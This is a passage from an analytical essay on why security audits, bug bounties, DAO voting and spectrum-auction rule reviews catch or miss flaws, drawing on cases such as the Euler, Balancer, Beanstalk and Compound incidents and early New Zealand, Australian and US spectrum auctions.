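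It is also unclear whether a larger bounty would have helped. In negotiations after the theft, Euler's co-founder asked the thief whether the bounty had been too small. The thief replied that he hadn't really considered it, that he was too inexperienced to know his options, and that the attack had seemed hypothetical until the last minute. This is weak evidence, because a thief who hopes to avoid prosecution has good reason to sound naive, but it suggests that some people who find flaws never compare the payoffs in the way the simple reporting model assumes. He eventually returned assets worth about $240 million, more than the original $197 million because the price of Ethereum's currency had risen.

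Beyer explains the case differently. He groups Euler with thefts in which the deployed code differed from the audited code, because the code was changed later, sections were excluded from the audit, or the audited version was never deployed. He doesn't say which of these applied to Euler. His description fits the work of some of Euler's six auditors, since the donation function was added after the protocol launched. According to CryptoPotato's summary of a post-mortem by Omniscia, one of the six, the function was outside the scope of all Omniscia's audits.

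The general classification does not fit Sherlock. According to rekt.news, Sherlock took responsibility for missing the flaw when it reviewed the repair, and it paid $3.3 million of the claim within a day. Because the admission cost Sherlock so much money, it is better evidence than the classification. The flaw was new to most of the auditors, but Sherlock had examined the function and approved it.

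Euler then rebuilt its protocol and had it reviewed much more heavily. After several audits, a $1.25 million contest drew more than 600 participants, who found no high- or medium-severity flaws, according to Euler Finance. If each participant independently had a 0.5% chance of spotting a given flaw, at least one of them would have found it about 95% of the time. With a 0.01% chance each, that falls to about 6%. The result is therefore good evidence that no ordinary errors remained, but much weaker evidence that there were no flaws as obscure as the earlier one, which had been public for eight months.

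### Balancer: a warning without a severity

Balancer holds tokens in shared pools and uses a formula to calculate what a trader must pay for the tokens they take out. The program has to round the amounts, and the safe practice is to round in the pool's favour. One step always rounded down, even when this undercharged the trader.

The rounding error is too small to matter on ordinary amounts but can be large on tiny ones, because rounding 17.99 down to 17 loses more than 5%. In November 2025 attackers shrank the balances of certain pools until the error was large enough to profit from, then exploited it many times.

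Balancer's developers had known about the rounding from the start. They wrote in a comment beside the code that they expected its impact "to be minimal", and that there would be no rounding error unless somebody replaced a particular function. Between July and September 2021 they replaced that function in three new kinds of pool, including the kind that the attackers later drained. The rounding code had not changed, but it could now produce errors in those pools.

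Balancer's own list of audits, together with accounts from Brener and colleagues, Trail of Bits and Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025), gives the following history:

| Date | Reviewer | What the reviewer examined | Outcome for this flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 2021 | OpenZeppelin | The central vault and two early kinds of pool | Rounding was harmless in these pools |
| April 2021 | Trail of Bits | Much the same code | Reported other rounding problems; this flaw did not yet exist |
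| August–September 2021 | OpenZeppelin | Changes to one early kind of pool | New kinds of pool were out of scope |
| October 2021 | Trail of Bits | Two of the new kinds of pool | Reported a rounding problem of "undetermined severity" |
| September 2022 | Trail of Bits | The kind of pool later drained | A library of pool arithmetic was out of scope |
| September 2022 | Certora | The same kind of pool | Proved properties that the flaw did not violate |
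| August 2023 | A bounty hunter | Pools with a related flaw | Reported the related flaw and earned $1 million |

In 2021, Balancer added one of its new kinds of pool to its code during OpenZeppelin's second audit. Ten days after that audit ended, it added the kind that attackers later drained. OpenZeppelin has an interest in reporting this timing, but its dates come from the public record of code changes.

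Trail of Bits came closest to catching the flaw. It describes its October 2021 report as a review of linear pools, but Balancer's list also includes "Stable Phantom" pools in the scope. Brener and colleagues explain that Balancer later renamed these Composable Stable Pools, the kind that lost the money. The reviewers were therefore looking at an early version of the vulnerable pools when they raised the problem and advised Balancer to run automated tests on the rounding of every arithmetic operation.

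The reviewers had no convincing attack to demonstrate, and few people in 2021 thought that rounding errors threatened large sums. In its *balancer contracts audit*, which covered the first version of Balancer, OpenZeppelin rated a finding titled "Rounding errors are not always in favor of the pool" as low severity. That was different code, but the judgement was typical. "Undetermined severity" was a more honest label than "low", but owners use severity to decide what to repair, and it is unclear how to prioritise a finding without a rating. Trail of Bits now rates the lack of a thorough rounding policy as "weak", where it used to rate it "moderate".

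The 2022 scope exclusion may only partly explain why reviewers missed the error. Brener et al. and Certora both trace it to a step that scales the amounts before the pool applies its main formula. A reviewer could have noticed the rounding there without opening the excluded library. But to show how much an attacker could gain from it, the reviewer would have had to follow the numbers through the formula, and the exclusion made this less likely.

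Certora's review that month is the most instructive of the seven because its method, using software to prove that stated conditions always hold, should be the surest. The firm proved that users' balances never added up to more than the pool's total supply of shares, and that nobody could create shares without adding assets. The theft was possible without violating either condition. Certora had also simplified the pool arithmetic to make the proofs manageable, and such simplification can hide small rounding errors.

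With hindsight, Certora identified two conditions that would have exposed the flaw. Swapping one token for another and back should never leave a trader with more than they started with, and no user's action should reduce the value of a share. Certora says it routinely proves such conditions for other exchanges and lending services. In their estimate for tools of this kind, Chaliasos and colleagues assumed that somebody would think of the right condition in time, but in this case nobody did.

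### A near catch at Balancer in 2023

Two years before the theft, a bounty hunter using the name GothicShanon89238 showed that a rounding error in Balancer put about $242 million at risk. Balancer paid $1 million for the report. Immunefi's *Balancer Rounding Error Bugfix Review* explains that the error looked trivial by itself, since fees would normally cost an attacker more than the rounding gained, but three other features of the pools happened to remove those costs.

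Balancer could not pause the faulty pools. It disabled what it could and then asked depositors to withdraw, which also alerted potential attackers to the flaw. Quick action cut the amount at risk to $40 million, and 95% of depositors got out unharmed. Five days after the public warning, the security firm BlockSec saw the first attacks, which eventually took more than $2.12 million. The loss was less than 1% of the amount originally at risk, so it would be unreasonable to count this case as a failure of open review. Under a strict definition, however, it was not a catch, because somebody profited before the owners had finished repairing the flaw.

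The report also settled whether anyone could make money from this sort of rounding, a question Trail of Bits had left open in 2021. If anyone at Balancer or its auditors revisited the older finding, it did not lead to a repair in time. Balancer applied this experience in designing its next version, for which Certora helped it set and enforce a rounding direction for every calculation. The 2025 attack did not affect that version, but a lot of money was still in the old one.

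Certora identified the cause less than three hours after the attack began, although nobody had established in the previous four years that the flaw was dangerous. Outside experts also traced the fault very quickly at Euler. From the attacker's transactions, they knew which function to read and that it was worth reading. Reviewers have neither advantage, so how obvious a flaw looks after a theft is a poor guide to how obvious it was beforehand.

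Estimates of the loss vary partly because other projects had copied Balancer's code. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the combined loss for Balancer and the copies at more than $125 million, with about $45 million reportedly recovered. Balancer Labs, the company behind the protocol, began winding down in March 2026 (The Block, *Balancer Labs to shut down after $128 million exploit*, 2026). In September, its chief executive proposed closing the protocol itself (Harrison, *DeFi stalwart Balancer mulls shutdown after $130M hack*, 2026).

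### Hundred Finance and Sonne: a known flaw in copied code

Hundred Finance and Sonne Finance were lending services that ran copies of Compound's code, an older and larger protocol. In a newly opened market with hardly any deposits, a rounding error let an attacker use a tiny holding as collateral for large loans. The flaw resembles the one Kankodu reported at Euler, which also arose in empty markets.

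Thieves drained Hundred Finance in 2023. Trail of Bits notes that attackers then used the same vulnerability against several other protocols, including Sonne, which lost about $20 million in May 2024 by Veridise's figure. Accounts of the Hundred theft had been public for a year by then, so a reviewer of any Compound copy could have begun by checking for that flaw.

Sonne's developers said after the theft that they had known about the problem and normally avoided it by putting deposits into each new market before allowing anyone to borrow against them. For one new market, they scheduled the opening steps behind a timelock that let anyone carry them out when the delay ended, and the thief did so before the developers could. The safeguard depended on the order of the steps, which the code did not enforce.

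Projects that copy code benefit from its earlier reviews but also inherit its flaws, and the original developers may not know who they are. The Balancer theft also hit Beets, a copy on another blockchain, which lost about $3 million, according to Vora, Lei and colleagues' (2026) survey of the previous year's attacks. Later the same month, attackers used a different rounding flaw against a pool run by Yearn, an investment service. Trail of Bits sensibly advises projects to revise their tests after every new kind of attack, but small teams running copied code are the least likely to have someone assigned to do this.

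### Mango Markets: a rule that worked as written

Mango Markets, an exchange on Solana, let customers borrow against their unrealized profits as well as their deposits. Customers could bet on the price of Mango's own token, which was so thinly traded that a few million dollars could multiply its price. In October 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg drove the price up and borrowed more than $100 million against his gain. *Empirical Review of Smart Contract and DeFi Security* (2023) cites a press report that attributes the loss to market manipulation.

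The flaw was in the lending rule, which valued collateral at the market price however little trading lay behind it. The code had no error of the kind found at Euler or Balancer. The oracle supplied a price at which people really were trading, and the program lent on that basis. This is also the type of flaw that gave contest wardens the most trouble.

There is little evidence that anyone warned Mango. Press accounts after the theft cited a March 2022 message in the project's public chat that described this sort of attack. If they were right, an unpaid outsider found the flaw seven months early and it went unfixed. A chat message is easy to overlook because nobody has to rate it, reply to it or record a decision, and a team may see many such speculations for every one that matters. A formal submission with an estimate of the possible loss would have been harder to overlook. But whoever filed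 it would have been asking the owners to give up a feature their customers liked, which is a bigger request than adding a missing check.

Eisenberg argued publicly that he had only used the protocol as its developers designed it. A New York jury convicted him in April 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three verdicts, ruling that prosecutors had brought the two commodities charges in the wrong district and had not proved the false statement needed for wire fraud.

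The ruling on the commodities charges concerned where the trial took place, so it doesn't establish that such trading is legal. But it makes punishment look less certain for people who exploit a bad rule than for people who steal passwords, since the former can say they deceived nobody. In the earlier reporting model, *L*, the expected cost of exploiting a flaw, may therefore be lower for design flaws. If so, owners would need to offer larger bounties for these flaws, which reviewers already find hardest to catch.

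### MISO: a catch by an outside reader

SushiSwap, a decentralized exchange, ran a platform called MISO on which projects could auction new tokens. In August 2021, samczsun, a security researcher at the investment firm Paradigm, saw people discussing a large MISO auction and read its contract. He found that a bidder could make the auction count one payment several times. The auction also refunded any money above its fundraising limit, so an attacker could have claimed refunds of money they had never paid. About $350 million was at risk.

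The flaw came from the combination of two features, and samczsun stressed that each was safe alone. One let users bundle several actions into a single transaction, and the other accepted bids in ether. Both people and AI agents have trouble catching such flaws, because a reviewer can check each feature separately and correctly find nothing wrong with it.

The repair took hours and was finished before anyone stole anything. Samczsun and his colleagues contacted SushiSwap privately, and together they decided to buy the remaining tokens and close the auction early, which secured the money without revealing the flaw.

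This is the clearest example of published code letting a stranger find what its authors missed, but it also depended on much luck. The auction was new, large and widely discussed, so it attracted attention at the right moment. The reader was one of the best-known specialists in the field and earned a salary whether or not they found anything. Euler's donation function, by contrast, was a minor part of a repair to an established service, and nobody was talking about it. This difference fits the tendency of bounty hunters to move on to new targets.

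### Five points at which review fails

A review can go wrong in the search for flaws, in judging how much they matter, in the choice of what to examine, through changes made afterwards, or in what people do with the knowledge they gain. The cases fall out as follows:

| Point of failure | What goes wrong | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Search | People examine the faulty part and do not see the flaw | Sherlock's review of Euler's repair, and the bounty that followed; Certora's proofs for Balancer |
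| Judgement | Somebody sees the problem and cannot tell, or underrates, how much harm it could do | Balancer in 2021; probably Mango |
| Scope | The owner does not ask reviewers to examine the relevant part | Balancer's new pools in 2021 and its arithmetic library in 2022 |
| Change after review | Developers alter a system that reviewers have already examined | Balancer's replaced function; Euler's donation function, from the standpoint of its earlier auditors |
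| Follow-up | People know about the danger, but exposed systems stay in use | Balancer after August 2023; Sonne |

Some of these placements are debatable. Sonne could also go under "change after review", since opening a new market created the danger. Hundred Finance is hard to place because specialists already knew about problems with empty markets in 2023, but the theft made this version notorious.

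Adding reviewers, as Raymond recommended, mainly helps find flaws and perhaps judge how serious they are. It does little when a library is excluded from review or a team leaves old pools running. Among these thefts, only Euler's seems to have happened mainly because reviewers failed to find the flaw, and Euler had already tried the usual remedies.

Balancer appears in every row of the table, so better luck or better practice at any one point might have prevented the theft. Some of the remedies take little work. Balancer's developers wrote down the exact condition under which their rounding was safe, but only in a comment, which has no effect when somebody breaks the condition. An automatic test that failed when a new pool replaced the function would have forced them to reconsider the rounding in 2021. Brener and colleagues recommend keeping at least one security firm on a long-term contract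 so that somebody remembers why earlier decisions were made. OpenZeppelin would profit from such contracts, but this history supports the advice.

Even a prompt and accurate report helps only as far as the system's owner can act on it. SushiSwap lost nothing because it could end its auction early. In 2023, Balancer could not pause some of its pools, so it had to publish a warning that attackers could also read and hope that depositors saw it first.

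## Governance proposals: what voters notice before a change takes effect

SushiSwap could end its auction early because a few people controlled it. When a DAO controls a system instead, repairs and attacks may both have to go through a public vote, and token holders usually get several days to read the proposal. Token holders have approved honest mistakes, such as Euler's faulty repair, and outright thefts, even though open review should work well when the code is public and the readers have a deadline and own part of what is at stake.

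### From forum post to execution

In some DAOs, an informal poll follows the forum discussion, and a proposal's author can skip both. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, compared the rules of 48 Ethereum DAOs with large treasuries. Half hold binding votes on the blockchain, where code carries out the result. The other half vote on a website called Snapshot and rely on a trusted group to carry out the result, which the group can refuse to do.

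After an author submits a proposal, 11 of the 48 DAOs wait between one and seven days before voting opens, but eight open voting immediately or almost immediately. Nearly all the DAOs show a running total while voting is open. After approval, 15 of the 24 DAOs that vote on the blockchain impose a timelock of one to three days, which gives users who dislike the change time to withdraw their money. The other nine have no timelock.

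Few token holders vote. *SoK*, the 2024 survey of attacks on DAOs, examined 26 DAOs and found that holders voted with an average of about 5% of all tokens. Those who do vote may not check what happens to their votes. From April to August 2021, a bug on Tally, a popular voting website, turned votes against a proposal into votes in favour. Nobody discovered this for almost four months, although the blockchain publicly recorded every vote. There is no evidence that the bug changed a result.

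### Descriptions that don't match the code

A voter who reads only the description has to trust that the payload does what it says. Cai, Lu and colleagues (*Mind the Gap*, 2026) checked this for 10,190 proposals that DAOs on Ethereum had executed. Their software makes a private copy of the blockchain as it stood just after the author submitted the proposal. In this copy, it casts votes from the addresses of real past voters, moves the clock past each delay, executes the payload and records every action. The simulation worked for 9,098 proposals. A language model then looks for a passage in the description that accounts for each action, and flags the proposal if any action lacks one.

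On 144 proposals that people had already labelled, GPT-4o found 47% of the mismatches when asked whether the code did anything hidden, and 83% when it had to find supporting text for each action. All eight models in a wider comparison also found more mismatches when they checked each action separately. The full system costs about eight cents a proposal in model fees, so one person or voting website could check every proposal for all the holders, which would ease the free-riding problem.

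The system flagged 671 proposals. Human reviewers judged 69 of them malicious and 475 careless, and could not classify the other 127. About 6% of the proposals that the software could run had a confirmed mismatch, and fewer than 1% looked like attacks. The careless proposals often had very short or vague descriptions because administrators used proposals to log routine changes.

These counts are best treated as rough. Cai and colleagues describe all 69 malicious proposals as previously unreported in one place, but only nine in another. They also count a proposal as malicious only if its description actively misleads voters, and class those that just omit information as careless. One of their main examples is a proposal at Aggregated Finance that passed and moved 90 ether out of the treasury. Its entire description was the letter "a". This may well have been theft, but the description didn't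 actively mislead voters.

Another example may not have been an attack. Cai and colleagues list two trades by the DAO behind Fei, a digital currency, as disguised attempts to seize control, because the payloads changed who administered certain contracts. But the tokens in one trade were locked inside contracts, so handing over the contracts was probably how the buyer would receive them. Tribe DAO's *TIP-121c* names the buyer, Aave Companies, and sets out an escrow arrangement for its payment of $1 million in digital dollars. When Tribe DAO later proposed to shut down nearly all its governance, it kept the permissions related to this trade, which would be strange if the trade had been an attack.

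The detector's published accuracy comes from a separate set of 3,864 proposals that two experts had labelled. About 82% of its warnings were correct (its precision), and it found 98% of the mismatches (its recall). These are good results for a screening tool, since a false alarm wastes only a few minutes, while missing a theft can mean losing the whole treasury. But 893 of the labelled proposals, or 23%, had a mismatch. If mismatches were equally common in the larger collection, the detector should have flagged about 2,500 proposals there, almost four times as many as it did. In addition, according to the paper's appendix, the 69 malicious and 475 careless proposals came from sorting the 893, which would leave 349 unaccounted for.

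Even a perfect count would include only proposals that DAOs had executed, leaving out malicious ones that voters rejected or somebody cancelled. The 69 are therefore attacks that voters missed, and they don't show how often voters succeed. The catch rate would be about 90% if voters had stopped another 600 attacks, and about 9% if they had stopped another seven.

An earlier study, *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), found far more mismatches. More than 60% of the proposals it examined lacked a description consistent with their code. Only 34% had a description that mentioned the code's actions at all, and only about 10% had one that explained them completely. Requiring a consistent description is a stricter standard than looking for hidden actions. About 80% of the proposals the study collected came from XDAO, a platform where people can set up a DAO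 in minutes, so many of them probably involved little money. Still, if so many honest proposals have poor descriptions, voters can't treat a poor description as a sign of an attack.

### An honest mistake at Compound

Compound's Proposal 62 cost the lending protocol about $60 million, even though the proposal had an honest author and a detailed description. Compound rewarded its users with COMP, the token used to vote in its DAO. Lenders and borrowers in each market received rewards at the same rate, and in some markets borrowers earned more in rewards than they paid in interest. In September 2021 the developer Tyler Loewen proposed setting separate rates for lenders and borrowers and fixing three earlier bugs in the reward rules.

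The proposal had more review than most. In *Split COMP rewards distribution and bug fixes*, Loewen thanked several people for finding bugs and writing tests, and the company Compound Labs for reviewing the work. The new code had also run on a test network for nearly a month without apparent trouble. Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) reports a vote of 729,781 to none, with each token counting as one vote. A proposal to hire a risk-management firm, which took effect two days earlier, had attracted twice as many votes. This suggests that a technical change to reward rules got less attention than hiring a firm, though the vote totals don't show how many people read either proposal's code.

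According to a comment quoted in CryptoSlate's *How the tiniest of errors resulted in an $80 million loss*, the new reward code used "greater than" in two places where it should have used "greater than or equal to". The error let some users in six markets claim far more COMP than they were due. The payload installed the new code, just as Loewen had described, so comparing the description with the actions, the way Cai and colleagues do, would probably have found nothing wrong. To find the error, a reviewer had to follow the arithmetic for the accounts it affected.

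People noticed the problem soon after the change took effect, and within hours a developer who had worked on Proposal 62 proposed switching off the rewards. But Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* (2021) explains that any repair would take at least seven days because of the compulsory review, vote and timelock. The emergency proposal would also have broken other services that automatically claimed rewards for their users, so its author withdrew it after the vote. A better repair took effect on 8 October, nine days after the original mistake.

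More COMP kept flowing into the faulty contract, raising the amount at risk from an initial estimate of about 280,000 to nearly 500,000. By mid-October, users had returned 163,000 and left 130,000 unclaimed, and about 200,000 were still missing. Tally Newsletter points out that many recipients may have been lucky rather than malicious. A deliberate thief would presumably have returned less.

Compound then hired OpenZeppelin to audit the changes its community proposed. OpenZeppelin's *Compound case study* describes the programme, which also included security checklists for authors and monitoring of the live system. This seems a sensible response, since Proposal 62 had relied mainly on people already involved with the project. But audits of proposed code also have limits. OpenZeppelin's *A case for secure web3 operations* mentions that Compound's ether price feed failed even though three companies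 had audited the code. The code was valid, but the way it interacted with the rest of the system caused the failure.

### False descriptions at Tornado Cash and Beanstalk

Tornado Cash is a service that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from. In May 2023 an attacker bought some of its voting tokens and submitted a proposal that closely imitated one the token holders had already accepted. *SoK* reports that the resemblance helped persuade them to approve it. But the new proposal had an extra feature that let the attacker delete the approved code and replace it with code for withdrawing tokens belonging to the DAO.

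A careful reader could have found the extra feature by comparing the two proposals, but would have needed to know that it mattered. The feature did no damage by itself, and the harmful code did not exist until after the vote, so a trial run during voting would have shown only what the original code did. Ma and colleagues therefore check separately whether anyone can change a proposal's code after submission. They report that their methods together detected all 13 recent governance attacks they tested.

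Attackers also imitated earlier proposals or reused their descriptions. This worked at Pepe Cash but failed at BigCap and Yam. The tactic makes sense if voters are less careful with proposals that look routine.

Beanstalk issued a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar. Its rules let a two-thirds majority carry out an urgent proposal without waiting for the normal vote to end. On 17 April 2022 an attacker used a flash loan of about $1 billion to obtain that majority and pass a proposal the attacker had described as a donation to Ukraine. The proposal emptied the protocol. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept about $76 million after repaying the loan.

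Beanstalk's holders had about a day to read the attacker's proposals, and community members had reportedly warned before the attack that someone could vote with borrowed tokens. Researchers had warned MakerDAO, which issues a similar currency, in February 2020 that someone could take over its voting with a flash loan. That October, a project used a flash loan to speed up approval of its own proposal at MakerDAO, which then added further safeguards. By 2022 a reviewer could have recognized Beanstalk's flaw from these earlier cases, so the attack was mainly a failure to act on what people already knew.

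Beanstalk's emergency rule also shows how hard it is to fix the delay that hurt Compound. After Proposal 62, Tally Newsletter suggested that DAOs could create a fast track for urgent changes, with a shorter wait and a higher approval threshold. Beanstalk had a similar rule, but a two-thirds threshold gives little protection if someone can briefly borrow two-thirds of the votes. A fast track needs a way to exclude newly acquired tokens, such as counting only those that voters held before the proposal was submitted.

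Neither attack depended on a coding error like the one in Proposal 62, and this was typical. Of the 28 incidents in *SoK*, 14 involved control of a large block of tokens, nine involved deceptive or confusing proposals and other human weaknesses, nine involved flaws in code or a connected protocol, and four involved bribery. Some incidents belong to more than one group, but at least 19 involved no flaw in code or a connected protocol. *SoK* contrasts these incidents with audits, which concentrate on code. That contrast rests on a small set of critical findings, though audits that found nothing critical had a similar emphasis. An auditor may also be unable to rule out a hostile takeover, because a vote too expensive to buy on the day of the audit may be affordable a year later.

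### Attacks that people stopped

The same survey describes several hostile proposals that failed:

| DAO | Date | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Venus | September 2021 | The proposal passed, but the developers cancelled it |
| Build Finance, first attempt | February 2022 | Members raised the alarm on Discord, and holders voted it down |
| Yam | July 2022 | The team heard about suspicious activity and cancelled the proposal |
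| BigCap | September 2023 | The project posted a warning, and holders rejected the proposal |
| Indexed Finance, first attempt | November 2023 | A founder appealed for votes, and holders narrowly rejected the proposal |
| Kleros | December 2023 | Somebody noticed it and submitted a counter-proposal, which Kleros's own court chose |

The Yam team cancelled the proposal in time, and the treasury at risk was worth $3.1 million. Ma and colleagues appear to be mistaken in saying that the proposal succeeded and cost that amount.

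In at least four of the six cases, the project's founders, developers or staff warned others about the proposal or stopped it. This fits the expectation that people with a strong personal interest do most of the unpaid reviewing. The attack on Venus was also easy to notice because its author openly offered supporters $29 million in tokens.

Build Finance's holders defeated the first proposal, but the next day the attacker moved the tokens to another account and tried again. Nobody noticed this time, and the attacker took about $470,000. At Synthetify, an exchange whose DAO had been inactive for months, an attacker submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months to find out whether anybody was watching. Nobody else voted on any of them. The attacker then hid a theft in another proposal, which passed unopposed and cost the DAO about $230,000.

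Indexed Finance, a service for managing investments, came close to the same result. Interest in the project had declined after a hack in 2021, but its DAO still controlled some valuable tokens. On 16 November 2023 somebody spent ten hours buying voting tokens, proposed to take control of the remaining assets, voted, and then sold the voting tokens. A founder called for help, and enough holders responded to narrowly defeat the proposal. They also missed an easier defence, since anyone could have cancelled the proposal once the attacker no longer held enough tokens to make one.

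Expecting another attack, the community drafted a proposal that would make the assets permanently inaccessible. Six days after the first attempt, a second attacker arrived with more voting tokens than the defenders could match. But the defenders' proposal was due to take effect first, and the attacker had bought the tokens too late to vote on it. Neither side wanted to destroy the assets, so they negotiated, and the attacker accepted about $10,000 to withdraw. *SoK* attributes the escape to luck and unusual tactics. That seems right about the first vote, but the defenders could bargain with the second attacker only because they had prepared for another attack.

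### What a veto adds

After the second attempt, Indexed Finance's holders gave control of the assets to a small group of former contributors. Other DAOs keep the vote but let someone cancel a proposal before it takes effect. Pahari and colleagues looked at ten attacks from the 28 incidents in which somebody acquired enough tokens to push through a harmful proposal. In each of the five that failed, a trusted person or group could veto the proposal or decline to carry it out. The researchers describe someone having a veto in only one of the five successful attacks, the one at Yuan Finance.

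If the other four DAOs had no such safeguard, attackers failed in five of the six cases with one and in none of the four without one. If the safeguard made no difference, all five failures would fall in the group of six only about 2% of the time. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Pahari and colleagues do not name the five failures, and published accounts credit voters with defeating the hostile proposals at Build Finance, BigCap and Indexed Finance. A DAO that has appointed someone to cancel bad proposals is also more likely to have an active team watching for them. But a veto may also deter attacks, an effect that a comparison of actual attacks can't measure.

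The Yuan case suggests that a veto works only if the people who hold it are paying attention. An attacker bought 4% of the voting tokens and passed a proposal that handed over control of the DAO, while the veto holders did nothing. The attacker then created new tokens and exchanged them for about $280,000 in other currencies. The veto holders did block later attempts on the treasury.

A veto can also help when voters have noticed a proposal and still can't defeat it. In July 2024 a group with 29 blockchain addresses passed a proposal at Compound that was widely disliked on its forum. Token holders had defeated two earlier versions, with fewer votes against the second than the first, and they probably expected the third to fail too. But 82% of the votes in favour arrived in a short burst that began 34 minutes before voting closed, and the proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes out of more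 than a million. Forum members had estimated that the group held about 325,000 tokens, less than half the true number.

The opponents already knew what they disliked about the proposal, so reading the payload more closely would not have changed this result. They needed time to respond to the late votes. Some DAOs extend voting when a proposal reaches the required turnout near the deadline, and Lido, which manages staked cryptocurrency, on the last day of voting accepts only votes against a proposal. Pahari and colleagues think either rule would probably have defeated the Compound proposal. Compound instead decided to appoint someone with a veto. By April 2025, a group of community members who jointly control an account could cancel malicious proposals, according to a proposal by cylon, PGov and RexShinka (2025).

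Fifteen of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied had nobody who could block a malicious proposal, and seven of those also had freely tradable votes and no protection against last-minute voting. Some DAOs withhold this power on principle, because anyone who can cancel a theft can also cancel a change that most holders want. The developers of Venus did so when they overruled a majority that an attacker had offered to pay.

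A veto would not have helped with Proposal 62, because nobody knew about the error until the new code was running. Compound needed a quick way to stop the rewards after the change had taken effect. Tally Newsletter noted that Compound's competitor Aave could already make emergency changes without a full vote, but many DeFi users disliked giving a small group that much power.

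## Spectrum auctions before the sale: what design review caught

Companies that plan to bid for radio spectrum often get weeks or months to read the draft rules, unlike a DAO's token holders. A bad rule can make them lose a licence worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so hiring experts can be worth the expense.

Each licence covers a band of frequencies in a particular area. The rules for selling licences matter more than the rules of an ordinary auction because the value of one licence depends on which others the bidder wins. Two similar licences for San Francisco are substitutes, since a company that has one needs the other less. Licences for neighbouring regions are often complements, since a company that has both can let its customers roam, spread its fixed costs and avoid interference at the border. If companies have to bid on one licence without knowing what will happen to the others,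 they have to guess, and the licences may go to the companies that guess right by luck.

### Two public failures

In 1990 New Zealand began selling spectrum through second-price auctions. Each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. When only one item is for sale, no bidder can do better than bidding what the item is worth to them. Bidding less would not lower the price they pay, but it could lose them the item.

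On a consulting firm's advice, New Zealand ran separate second-price auctions for several nearly identical licences at the same time. *Putting Auction Theory to Work* (Milgrom, 2004) gives the results for seven national television licences. One company bid NZ$401,000 on each of six licences and won only one, for NZ$100,000. Another company bid on a single licence and won it for NZ$200,000. Sky Network TV won four with bids between NZ$1.1 million and NZ$2.4 million, though nobody else bid more than NZ$401,000 for any of them.

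The public was more interested in the prices. New Zealand had set no reserve price (minimum sale price), so a winner with no serious rival paid almost nothing. Milgrom quotes an account by the economist John McMillan in which one firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, and another bid NZ$7 million when the second-highest bid was NZ$5,000. Anyone could see such gaps because the government published the bids. For one lot, the New Zealand Gazette's *Radio Frequency Tendering* lists bids of NZ$307,700 from Broadcast Communications and NZ$45,000 from Telecom.

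The sales raised NZ$36 million, while consultants had projected NZ$250 million. This gap is a poor measure of the damage, since the projection may have been too high. A reserve price would have prevented the NZ$6 sale, but bidders would still have had to guess which licences to bid on. The government then switched to auctions in which winners pay their own bids. Milgrom points out that this did not guarantee higher prices, though it did hide the winners' profits from the public.

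Australia's 1993 sale of two satellite television licences went wrong after the bidding. The government invited sealed bids, and two unknown companies beat a consortium that included Rupert Murdoch and Kerry Packer. Hi Vision bid A$212 million and UCOM A$177 million, more than double what the industry had expected, according to the South China Morning Post's *Showdown over scandal satellite TV licences*. *Inquiry into Australian TV fiasco* (Milliken, 1993) reports that the communications department had replaced its usual 5% deposit with a registration fee of A$500. A deposit on Hi Vision's bid would have been A$10.6 million.

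Bidders could therefore offer more than they had and back out at almost no cost. Both companies had apparently made several bids, so they could also withdraw a high bid and keep a lower one. About three months later they admitted that they could not pay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite TV Bid Thrown Out* (1993). McAfee's *Auction Design for the Real World* gives the final prices after withdrawals as A$117 million and A$77 million.

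The department's normal rule would have prevented this flaw, so finding it did not take an auction theorist. The minister, Bob Collins, called the tender a "foul-up" and said his officials had not alerted him to the change. He may have had reasons to blame them, but if he was right, the flaw came from an unreviewed change to a rule that worked. The government brought back the 5% deposit for later bidders.

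### Who commented on the American rules

The US Congress authorized spectrum auctions in August 1993 and gave the FCC 210 days to write the rules. The agency had never run an auction. It published its proposals in September, took comments, and then let the commenters reply to one another. The FCC's *Implementation of Section 309(j) of the Communications Act* (1994), the order that set out the general rules, records 222 comments and 169 replies.

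The proposals were unusually complicated, and most of the companies knew little about auctions. Several hired academic economists to write their comments, and the FCC hired McMillan to help judge them. The main designs in the order were as follows:

| Client | Economists | Preferred design |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific Bell | Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson | Sell licences at the same time, and keep all of them open until bidding stops on every one |
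| PacTel | Preston McAfee | Sell licences at the same time, but close each one separately |
| NYNEX | Robert Harris and Michael Katz | Sell licences at the same time, over several rounds |
| Bell Atlantic | Barry Nalebuff and Jeremy Bulow | Sell most licences one after another, with similar ones grouped together |
| TDS | Robert Weber | Rely more on selling licences in sequence |
| National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency | Mark Bykowsky and Robert Cull (staff) | Allow bids on any combination of licences |

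The FCC proposed letting companies make a single all-or-nothing bid for nationwide coverage, which would win if it exceeded the combined bids for the separate licences. NTIA's staff objected that allowing only one package would give some licences to companies that did not value them most. Milgrom and Wilson objected that it would encourage free riding. Suppose one company bids $90 million for a package of two licences. Two regional companies value the licences at $60 million each and have so far bid $40 million each. To win, they need to add just over $10 million between them. Either could afford this, but each would rather the other paid, so the package bid may win even though the licences are worth more to the regional companies. The FCC dropped the proposal.

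This looks like a successful catch, and the commenters' interests help explain it. Pacific Bell was a regional company in California, so a rule that favoured nationwide bids would have hurt it. MCI, a long-distance company with no spectrum of its own, took the other side and lobbied the FCC to sell national licences. Ownership limits would have barred most existing wireless companies from buying one, so MCI might have got it cheaply. McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie, in *The Greatest Auction in History*, call MCI's effort "one of the most obvious examples of self-interested lobbying".

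They also write that the academics were generally unwilling to defend their clients' goals when these conflicted with the public interest. This may be true, but all three had worked on these or later auctions as advisers or officials. The nationwide bid does not test the claim, because Pacific Bell's economists had a sound objection to the rule and their client also wanted it gone.

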